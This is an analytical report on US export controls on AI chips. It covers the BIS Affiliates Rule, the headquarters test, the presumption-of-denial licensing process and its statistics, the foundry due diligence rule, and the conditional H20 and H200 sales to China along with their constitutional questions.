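BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners. In its own example, listed Company A holds 35 per cent of Company C and listed Company B holds 15 per cent. Neither controls C, but the rule applies because their stakes add up to exactly 50 per cent. The owners need not be on the same list. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2025) gives a case in which the rule applies because an Entity List company owns 15 per cent and a Military End-User List company owns 35 per cent.

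The owners' listings may have different terms. Suppose that A's entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR and sets a presumption of denial, while B's requires one only for items on the Commerce Control List and provides for case-by-case review. BIS applies the terms of the most restricted owner, so company C is subject to A's. The size of each stake makes no difference, so A's terms would apply to the whole company even if A held 1 per cent and B held 49 per cent.

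The same principle applies to the footnotes. If one of the listed owners has footnote 4, which is used for AI chip designers, that footnote's foreign direct product rule also applies to the subsidiary. A Chinese chip designer could not avoid the footnote by ordering from a Taiwanese factory through a new company that it half owned.

Ownership often runs through several companies, which makes the calculation less intuitive. BIS modelled its rule on one that Treasury has long used for sanctions. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) explains that, under Treasury's method, a company counts as fully restricted if restricted owners hold at least half of it, and so does every share it holds in other companies. If they hold less than half, none of its shareholdings count as restricted. The table applies this method to a listed company A, an intermediate company B and a company C at the end of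 the chain.

| Holdings | A's economic share of C | Does the rule cover C? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 60% of C; A owns 40% of C directly | 69.4% | Probably not |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 60% of C; A owns 40% of C directly | 70% | Yes |

In the middle row, A's economic share of C is 0.49 × 60 + 40, or 69.4 per cent. But A's 49 per cent stake in B is below the 50 per cent threshold, so B's 60 per cent of C is not counted and only A's direct 40 per cent is. If A buys another 1 per cent of B, B becomes restricted, its 60 per cent counts in full, and restricted companies own all of C. The row includes "probably" because BIS has not said outright that it follows Treasury on this case. Davis Polk infer that it would, since BIS said it was adopting Treasury's rule.

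A company can therefore be mostly Chinese-owned in economic terms and still escape the rule, while another with a 25 per cent interest is caught. Kharon notes that the rule is based on shareholding, not control. If a listed company held 49 per cent of another company's shares and could appoint its whole board, its stake would still be below the threshold.

BIS deals with such cases through its red flags, which include a significant minority stake held by a listed company and shared directors. When either is present, the seller must make sure that the goods are not going to the listed company. Under a new red flag, a seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer must find out how large the stake is. If the seller cannot, it must apply for a licence unless an exception is available.

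The rule imposes strict liability, so a seller who ships to a covered company without a licence breaks the law even if the seller did not know who owned it. But BIS considers the seller's knowledge when it sets the penalty.

### The headquarters test

Since November 2023, the rules for AI chips have required a licence for sales to buyers if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This covers subsidiaries without naming them on a list. The seller has to trace the chain of ownership to the top company and find out where it is headquartered, but does not have to add up ownership percentages.

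In the spring of 2026 some sellers doubted whether this test still applied. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the doubt arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test for top-grade chips into a new worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, and BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

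Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026. BIS issued its guidance on Sunday 31 May and said the test had applied throughout. Tech Times, relying on Bloomberg, says officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article says the gap may have lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about a year after the announcement.

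BIS has the better legal argument. Its promise of non-enforcement covered only what was new in the Diffusion Rule, and the headquarters test was 14 months older than that rule. Lawyers who spoke to the South China Morning Post also considered the guidance a clarification (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*), though China's Ministry of Commerce called it an abuse of export controls. A seller could still have misread the rules in good faith. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", which suggests that BIS thought some shipments had gone ahead without licences.

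BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) later confirmed that the test covers computers and other products containing top-grade chips as well as the chips themselves. In November 2026 BIS extended the test to the customers of data centres that rent out computing power.

### A subsidiary in Singapore

Suppose an AI company that is headquartered in Beijing and is not on the Entity List owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary wants to buy H100s and some ordinary servers without AI chips. The table shows whether the subsidiary would need a licence under each test, and what would change if BIS listed the parent for all items subject to the EAR.

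| Parent | Purchase | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | H100s | Licence needed | No effect |
| Unlisted | Ordinary servers | No effect | No effect |
| Listed | H100s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Listed | Ordinary servers | No effect | Licence needed |

When a subsidiary's parent is unlisted, only the headquarters test applies, because the Affiliates Rule counts only listed owners. Once BIS lists the parent, the Affiliates Rule matters too, but mainly for goods other than AI chips. While the rule is suspended, a listed company's subsidiary can still buy ordinary American servers, networking equipment and software on its own account, unless it is acting as a front.

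In November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement for H100s to five more countries, including Singapore. The requirement excludes only buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, so the headquarters test now adds little there. The test still determines whether a licence is needed if the same subsidiary orders the chips for a data centre in Germany.

Joint ventures are harder to classify. If a listed Chinese company and an unlisted Singaporean one each own half of a venture based in Singapore, the Affiliates Rule covers the venture. Whether the headquarters test also covers it depends on which owner, if either, is the "ultimate parent", and BIS's May guidance gives no percentage for deciding that.

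### How many companies the rule would cover

The largest published estimate is for China alone. WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, searched its corporate ownership data from 18 October 2025 for companies in which listed or sanctioned parties held at least 50 per cent, alone or together. It found more than 20,000, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List.

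The count includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number of active buyers must be lower, but WireScreen's announcement doesn't give it. WireScreen also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so a few large groups probably account for much of the total.

Shortly before BIS published the rule, Kharon examined companies from all countries on the Entity List, which then had 3,396 parties. It found thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most belonged to Russian and Chinese companies, but hundreds were in trading and financial centres such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. The rule BIS adopted would not cover the American ones. Both firms sell the ownership data that exporters would need to comply, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a large number,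 though neither figure is implausible given how many subsidiaries a big Chinese state-owned group can have.

BIS estimated that the rule would bring 245 more licence applications a year, far fewer than these counts might suggest. Many of the covered companies may buy nothing American, or their suppliers may stop selling to them rather than apply for a licence. In the second case, the rule would stop many more sales than the number of applications implies.

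### Evasion and the cost of checking

BIS justifies the rule by arguing that listed companies can set up new companies faster than officials can find and list them. An automatic rule removes that delay. The argument is strong for subsidiaries that a listed company owns openly, since it makes little sense to refuse a server to a parent but sell it to its wholly owned subsidiary.

The rule is weaker against determined smugglers, who can sell shares until the listed party's stake falls to 49 per cent, or use a company that belongs on paper to a friend or an employee. BIS still depends on red flags and investigations to catch them. It asked the public whether the threshold should be lower, but no ownership threshold would catch a front company whose real owner appears in no register.

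Exporters object mainly to the burden of checking. They used to check a customer by searching for its name in the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the main American lists of restricted parties. Under the Affiliates Rule a clean result is no longer enough, because the rule also covers subsidiaries that are not on the list. Davis Polk conclude that BIS expects exporters to collect and analyse ownership information in nearly all transactions. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) note that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and question whether full compliance would be feasible if BIS penalised sellers who had used a good tool and found nothing.

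BIS replies that companies should already be doing this work for Treasury's 50 per cent rule. That is fair to large American exporters, who can add the new lists to their existing checks. But a distributor in Penang that resells American servers within Malaysia may never have needed to trace a customer's shareholders, because Treasury's rules mostly apply to Americans and to dealings in the United States. The EAR cover the distributor too, because they apply to anyone who handles the goods.

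A seller who cannot establish a customer's ownership can apply to BIS for a licence. If BIS finds that listed owners hold less than 50 per cent, it returns the application with a note that no licence is needed. A subsidiary can also ask the End-User Review Committee to exempt it. But applying for a licence takes time, and a competitor may not have to apply. An exemption from an existing entry requires the same unanimous vote as a removal.

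On balance, the evasion argument is stronger. The old standard let a listed company keep buying through subsidiaries whose ownership was on public record, which suppliers can check at moderate cost. Strict liability is harder to defend where the records are missing or false. BIS could promise not to penalise a seller whose documented search found no listed owner, and still keep nearly all of the rule's benefit. For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers most of these subsidiaries and requires less of the seller, so the suspension matters more for the other American goods that listed AI companies buy.

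## What a presumption of denial does to a licence application

When a supplier needs a licence, its chance of getting one depends largely on the review policy for that item, destination and buyer. The EAR use four main policies but don't define any of them, so suppliers have to work out what each one means from individual rules and from what officials do.

| Policy | Officials' starting point | An AI-related case |
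|---|---|---|
| Presumption of approval | Grant the licence unless there is a reason not to | AI chips for a Saudi company with no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, under the October 2023 rule |
| Case-by-case review | No default either way | Nvidia's H200 for a buyer in China, since January 2026 and on conditions |
| Presumption of denial | Refuse unless the applicant gives sufficient reason | Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips for a buyer in China |
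| Policy of denial | Refuse, apart from exceptions written into the rule | AI chips for a buyer in Russia |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation on AI chips for China, as revised in January 2026, contains two of these policies. Officials apply "a case-by-case license review policy" to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter supplies certain certifications. They apply "a presumption of denial" to all other applications involving Macau, a D:5 country or a company headquartered in one.

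### Who has to persuade whom

Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the risks of a sale against the reasons for allowing it, with no default outcome. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence if the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, and they don't have to show that the buyer would misuse the goods. The applicant has to convince the reviewing departments, normally Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, that the sale would not do the harm the rule exists to prevent.

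The EAR set no standard of proof for overcoming a presumption of denial and give no general list of sufficient reasons, so past approvals are the best guide. An applicant can argue that the goods are too ordinary to matter, or that the buyer can easily get them elsewhere. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a summary of its licensing record on China, notes that since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider foreign availability. The availability argument works well for a maker of touchpads but is much weaker for a maker of the fastest AI chips, because BIS controls those chips to deny China something it struggles to obtain in other ways.

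A presumption of denial also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, it estimated it would receive 100 more applications a year, because companies are less likely to apply when they expect a refusal. Approval rates therefore leave out sales for which suppliers never sought a licence.

### One application, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers to a Chinese company whose Entity List entry carries a presumption of denial. The seller applies for a licence online, naming every party to the sale and giving the servers' classification, quantity, value and intended use.

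BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to Defense, State and Energy. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department misses the deadline, it counts as having no objection.

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out what happens when the departments disagree:

| Stage | Time allowed | Running total |
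|---|---|---|
| BIS checks and refers the application | 9 days | 9 |
| Defense, State and Energy make recommendations | 30 days | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days | 53 |
| A department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides | 5 + 11 days | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board, which decides | 5 + 11 days | 85 |
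| A department appeals to the president | 5 days | 90 |

By law, BIS must resolve a licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question.

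The Operating Committee's chair comes from Commerce and does not have to follow the majority of departments. The two higher bodies, made up of more senior officials, decide by majority vote. A single department can therefore delay a licence by appealing, but it needs the support of other departments to block it.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the GAO that departments were using the dispute process for matters that licensing and reviewing staff could have settled between themselves, and that this took extra time. The GAO also asked BIS to consult the other departments before removing licence conditions they had agreed on, even if BIS considered the conditions redundant. A department may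 have supported a licence only because of such a condition, for example that the exporter would not pass certain technology to China.

If officials decide against the sale, BIS sends the seller a notice of intent to deny. The notice gives the legal basis and, as far as secrecy allows, the specific objections. It also lists any changes that might make the sale acceptable, such as a smaller quantity or a different product. The seller has 20 days to reply. The refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS tells the seller otherwise.

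The seller then has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, the agency that refused the licence. The under secretary's decision is final, and ECRA rules out most challenges in court.

### Where applications stall

Many applications end in neither approval nor refusal. BIS can return an application "without action" if crucial information is missing and BIS cannot correct the problem. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that this also happens when an applicant answers too late. BIS uses the same label when it finds that a sale needs no licence. After a return, the seller may therefore be free to ship or may have to apply again. A return does not lead to a notice of intent to deny.

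Other applications wait without a decision. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would make BIS report how many applications are at each stage. After receipt, an application may be on hold, with another department, signed off by a licensing officer, countersigned or validated. An application can therefore get through review by all four departments and still lack the final signature.

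In early 2025, BIS placed some new applications on hold before any other department had seen them. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that some applications in BIS's online tracking system had moved from "Hold Without Action" to review by other departments. Several industry lawyers believed BIS was still holding more sensitive cases, including those for advanced technology bound for China.

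A year later, American technology exporters told CSIS that the delays had continued. Its survey, conducted between January and March 2026, received 31 substantive responses. Fifty-six per cent of the companies said their applications took over 180 days on average, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, against 135 for the others. Several said that applications for China were stuck at final approval while staff waited for guidance from BIS's leaders. Some companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

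The survey was small, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to answer. CSIS also distributed it through trade associations that want faster licensing. But another industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), had similar results. It found applications that had been pending for one to two years, and 56 per cent of companies said that comparable applications used to take one to three months.

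BIS's official average is much shorter, at 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Both figures can be correct because BIS's average covers all countries and includes only applications it has finished processing. An application that has sat unsigned for a year does not count until BIS decides it or sends it back.

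The average is also a poor measure of changes under the Trump administration. A letter to BIS posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023, and links the delays to the loss of roughly 20 per cent of Commerce's staff. But BIS reports that the average was already 60 days in 2024, under President Biden. The surveys are better evidence of a recent change because they describe applications that companies would once have expected BIS to decide within a few months.

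### The same server for four buyers

For example, an American company might plan to ship a server containing H100 chips from the United States to a listed company in December 2026. The listed company's entry covers all items subject to the EAR and carries a presumption of denial, as most do.

| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company in China | Yes | Its listing, and the chips' destination | Presumption of denial |
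| Unlisted company in China | Yes | The chips' destination | Case by case with the required certifications; otherwise presumption of denial |
| Unlisted Chinese company's German subsidiary | Yes | The parent's headquarters | Presumption of denial |
| German company in Germany with no Chinese parent | No | None applies | None |

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes a second, both below the limits for case-by-case review. That does not help the listed company, because the exporter has to certify that controls on particular end users do not prohibit the sale.

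The German subsidiary faces a harsher policy than its parent in Beijing because the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the policy only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. This is odd, since American officials can usually inspect a data centre in Germany more easily than one in China. The presumption would also apply if the seller shipped the same server to Beijing from a warehouse in Taiwan instead of from the United States.

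If the servers contained Blackwell chips, which exceed the limits, the unlisted company in China would also face a presumption of denial. An ordinary commercial server without AI chips would generally need a licence only if sold to the listed company. The German company could buy any of these servers without a licence unless the seller knew that the company would rent large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese companies. The sale would then need a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would review the application case by case.

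### How many applications succeed

BIS's report for 2025 has no separate figures for China, so the most useful official ones are from 2022. According to figures that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, presented to Congress, reported by Shepardson for Reuters, the departments approved 69.9 per cent of applications involving China in the 2022 budget year and denied or returned the other 30.1 per cent, taking about 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all countries. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023) reports figures from another BIS official showing that about 26 per cent were denied or returned that year.

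Most of the unsuccessful applications were probably returned rather than refused. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* calculates that counting returned applications lowers China's approval rate by 20 percentage points. If the gap was the same in the 2022 budget year, BIS approved about 90 per cent of the applications it decided. That would mean it refused about 8 per cent of all China applications and returned about 22 per cent.

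These figures cover every kind of controlled item and every review policy, so they do not reveal how applicants fare under a presumption of denial. Figures for listed companies come closer, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to most of them. BIS published totals for Chinese parties on the Entity List from 2018 to 2023:

| | Total | Approved | Denied, revoked or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
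| Applications | 3,934 | 2,641 (67%) | 1,293 (33%) |
| Stated value | $880 billion | $335 billion (38%) | $545 billion (62%) |

Officials approved two-thirds of the applications, but these made up well under half of the total value. Approved applications averaged about $127 million and unsuccessful ones about $421 million, so larger sales were evidently less likely to be approved.

Most of this trade involved Huawei, a telecommunications group that BIS listed in 2019, and SMIC, a chipmaker it listed in 2020. Applications involving listed Chinese parties rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, and BIS attributes much of the increase to these two companies.

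Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* covers the period from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. BIS handled 169 applications to supply Huawei. It approved 113, worth $61.4 billion, and returned 48, worth $29.8 billion, so it refused at most eight. In the same period, it approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, refused one application and returned 17.

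Of the 113 Huawei licences, 105 were for goods that typically need no licence for other Chinese buyers, though critics in Congress saw these approvals as proof that the Entity List had many loopholes. BIS says its approvals for Huawei included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors. An inspector general's audit examined 76 of the 17,801 China applications that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that all 76 approvals complied with the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China Report Says*. The audit did not establish whether the rules were strict enough.

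The dollar values are much higher than what suppliers shipped. A licence is generally valid for four years, and its value is the exporter's estimate of what it might sell in that time. BIS says exporters leave a substantial number of licences partly unused. If two suppliers compete for the same order and both obtain licences, the order's full value counts twice even though only one will make the sale.

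The foreign direct product rule inflated the Huawei figures further. From August 2020 it covered foreign-made consumer goods that had not previously needed American permission. A company could also need a licence to sell testing equipment to a foreign factory if it knew the factory would use the equipment on products for Huawei. That licence would count as one involving Huawei, even though Huawei would never receive the equipment.

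### Is the presumption a ban?

BIS can legally grant a licence under a presumption of denial, and it insisted in 2024 that the Entity List "is not an embargo". The Huawei and SMIC approvals, which people often cite as evidence for this, are weak support because these two companies, unlike most on the list, had policies that provided for case-by-case review of many goods. Their record shows that a listed company can keep buying American goods, but not that applicants often overcome a presumption of denial.

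The approval rate also makes licensing look more permissive than it is. BIS publishes its policy for each listed company, so suppliers mostly apply for sales they expect it to allow. BIS could approve 67 per cent of those applications even if its policy blocked nearly all the sales that suppliers most want to make.

More recent practice is close to a ban. BIS says it granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under the Biden administration, but only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. The rate fell from about 130 a quarter to about five. The 16 were for unusual situations, such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. BIS presents this as the end of "rubber-stamping", but it has not said how many suppliers applied, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate.

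The small number covers the whole list, including companies whose entries provide for case-by-case review, so the written policy explains only part of the change. A presumption of denial makes refusal easy to justify, but officials can also stop sales under case-by-case review, for instance by leaving applications unsigned. In 2026 the presumption of denial works as a ban on nearly all sales to listed companies, though a later administration could start granting licences again without changing the rules.

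Congress has asked for better figures through the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which requires Commerce to report to congressional committees every year on licence applications and end-use checks. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) quotes a lawyer who expects applications covered by the law to take longer because officials will know that Congress will see the results. The first report was due in August 2026, but the public may not see the details because the law requires Commerce to report to the committees.

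### The presumption about what a chip is

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 makes contract chipmakers presume that advanced logic chips are top-grade AI chips until someone shows otherwise. This presumption determines whether a chip needs a licence, not how officials judge the application. A presumption of denial applies only afterwards, if the chip needs a licence and is going to a restricted buyer.

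The rule addresses the difficulty chipmakers can have in judging the performance of chips they make for customers. The customer owns the design, and the contract may forbid the chipmaker to study it closely. Even with full access, the chipmaker may find it hard to tell how fast the finished chip will run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously told chipmakers to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the AI-chip thresholds. A dishonest customer could order dies just below the warning level and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

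BIS therefore based the rule on the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which a chipmaker can check. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that the presumption also covers logic chips with non-planar transistors. The chipmaker can overcome the presumption if the designer is approved or authorised, or if the chipmaker or an approved packaging company attests to the transistor count. A chipmaker that packages the chip itself must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

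Approved designers are companies that the End-User Review Committee has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and a separate list named 24 approved packaging companies. Authorised designers have not been vetted this way, but they qualify if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that mostly cooperate with US controls, and have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also give the chipmaker information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter.

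Authorised status is meant to be temporary. After 31 December 2026, only designers that have applied for approval will have it, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved this date from April to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process their applications. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

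In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the options for chip designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Until then, a small design firm in Singapore could have relied on an approved packaging company to count the transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the options now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where AI chips need a licence, a group that Singapore and four other countries joined that month. None of the five is among the locations whose designers can become authorised, so the surest option for a firm there is to seek approval. Otherwise the chipmaker may have to apply for a licence, even for a chip that has nothing to do with AI.

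BIS restricts the approved-packager option to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. In the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) describes the option as a fast track for orders from third-country designers and expects the restriction to hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies. A transistor count is reliable evidence about a chip, whoever designed it, as long as the packaging company is honest. Restricting the option by the designer's location gives BIS a chance to vet possible shell companies, but it also delays legitimate designers whose chips are plainly too small to be AI processors.

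## Conditional sales to China: the H20 and H200 licences

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to be legal to sell there. Eight months later President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the processing performance. BIS had not raised its published performance thresholds in the meantime. Instead, the government required a payment, approval of each buyer and, from January 2026, a long set of certifications.

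### From the H20 to the H200

The published controls did not cover memory speed, and the H20 could fetch data from memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100. On 9 April 2025, Nvidia received the "is informed" letter that closed this gap. It required a licence to sell any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds to China and the other D:5 countries, so Nvidia could not avoid the requirement by reducing the chip's processing speed further. Officials said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mostly for stock and components for a product it could no longer sell.

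On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences after all. AMD received a similar assurance for its China chip, the MI308. In August Trump confirmed that both companies would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20 per cent. BIS then issued licences, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

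Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, places it after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which the government had kept from China since 2022, and has more and faster memory. By then, American buyers had moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so officials could present the H200 as a generation old.

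### What an exporter has to certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The rule offers case-by-case review in return for certifications, which an exporter can supply with its application or commit to supplying before export.

The rule's two ceilings let in the H200 and a rival chip from AMD but keep out Blackwell:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
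|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in the rule | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the TPP ceiling to admit AMD's chip, which falls under it by less than 1 per cent. All memory attached to the processor counts towards the memory ceiling, whether or not it is in the same package. BIS also says that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes chips designed later to fit the ceilings.

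The volume cap limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Both totals cover the period from the product's American launch to the date of the application.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers and has already exported 300,000 to China:

- American total: 1,000,000 × 15,800 = 15.8 billion TPP
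- Cap for China and Macau: 15.8 billion × 0.5 = 7.9 billion TPP
- In chips: 7.9 billion ÷ 15,800 = 500,000
- Still available: 500,000 − 300,000 = 200,000

For a single product, the TPP cancels out and the cap is half the number of chips. BIS describes the cap this way, in terms of shipments, in its explanation of the rule. The two versions could produce different caps only if officials pooled chips of different speeds.

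The cap on a chip's sales to China is half of its cumulative American sales. Chips that Nvidia ships to Germany do not raise the cap on an older product, and neither do American sales of Blackwell chips. The cap never falls, but it stops growing once Americans stop buying that product. The rule also removes the incentive to make a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

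The exporter must also certify that filling Chinese orders will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for Americans. This is easy to certify for chips already in a warehouse but hard for new production, because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. If American customers were waiting for Blackwell chips, Nvidia could hardly certify that a large new run of H200s for China would not affect their orders.

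The licences also bar military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and anyone on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them over a network. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of any customers who will rent the chips remotely and are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. So Alibaba could buy H200s under such a licence, but it could not let Apex, its Singapore subsidiary on the Entity List, log in to them.

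One of these terms restricts model weights as well as chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to any end user the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Several large Chinese cloud companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the term would stop them from publishing a model they had trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not discuss this case when it issued the rule, and it would struggle to prove which chips a Chinese company had used to train a given model.

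All the conditions on buyers are hard to enforce. The exporter has to vouch for what its customer will do, relying largely on the customer's word, and American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. The conditions on volume and supply are easier to enforce because the evidence is in Nvidia's own records.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered there, have no Chinese parent and hold no stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample it picks from each batch, checking processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links to other chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another.

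The test adds little security, because Nvidia has no obvious reason to slip faster chips into a shipment, and restricted chips have not been reaching China mislabelled as H200s. It does more to help the government tax the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could ship it straight from there to Shenzhen. But the laboratory must be in the United States, and BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country first, and the government can tax them when they do.

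### The payment and the Constitution

The government never published a legal basis for the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected to receive "15% or more" but had issued no regulation requiring it. The arrangement was a political understanding between the president and two companies that wanted licences.

Critics objected that the revenue share was an export tax. Article I of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has read those words strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge rose with the value of the cargo. The court held that a genuine fee for a service has to match the cost of the service. A percentage of revenue would fail that test. A second problem is that ECRA bars the government from charging fees for processing licence applications.

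The government could answer the Export Clause objection by saying that the companies had agreed to pay, although an agreement made to get a licence is not very voluntary. Its better answer was that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China had never been exported from an American state, so the clause might not apply. ECRA's ban on fees has no such geographical limit, which makes it the stronger objection to the H20 arrangement. No court has had to decide either question, because someone who had suffered a loss would need to sue, and the companies that would have paid preferred to have the licences.

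The government chose a more conventional method for the H200, a tariff. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, using a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. He exempted chips imported for most uses inside the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia routed H200s through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff. The duty on an H200 with a customs value of $30,000 is $7,500.

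An import tariff has a much firmer legal basis than an unwritten share of revenue, because Congress may tax imports and has delegated part of that power. But routing the H200 through the United States weakens the defence that worked for the H20, since the chip now leaves from an American state. A challenger could argue that a duty that exempts most chips staying in the country and falls on those about to leave is in effect a tax on exports. The government would probably succeed in replying that it collects the duty on arrival, regardless of what happens to the chips next, though the exemptions make this argument weaker than it would be for an ordinary tariff.

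The tariff also faces an objection of principle. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a sale that endangers national security any safer, and the government has no security reason to charge for a sale that poses no danger. The tariff might still discourage some sales, but it also gives the government a financial interest in approving them.

### What reached Chinese buyers

Buyers needed China's approval as well as America's. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese officials then pressed large technology companies to justify their orders. In January 2026, days before BIS published its rule, Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

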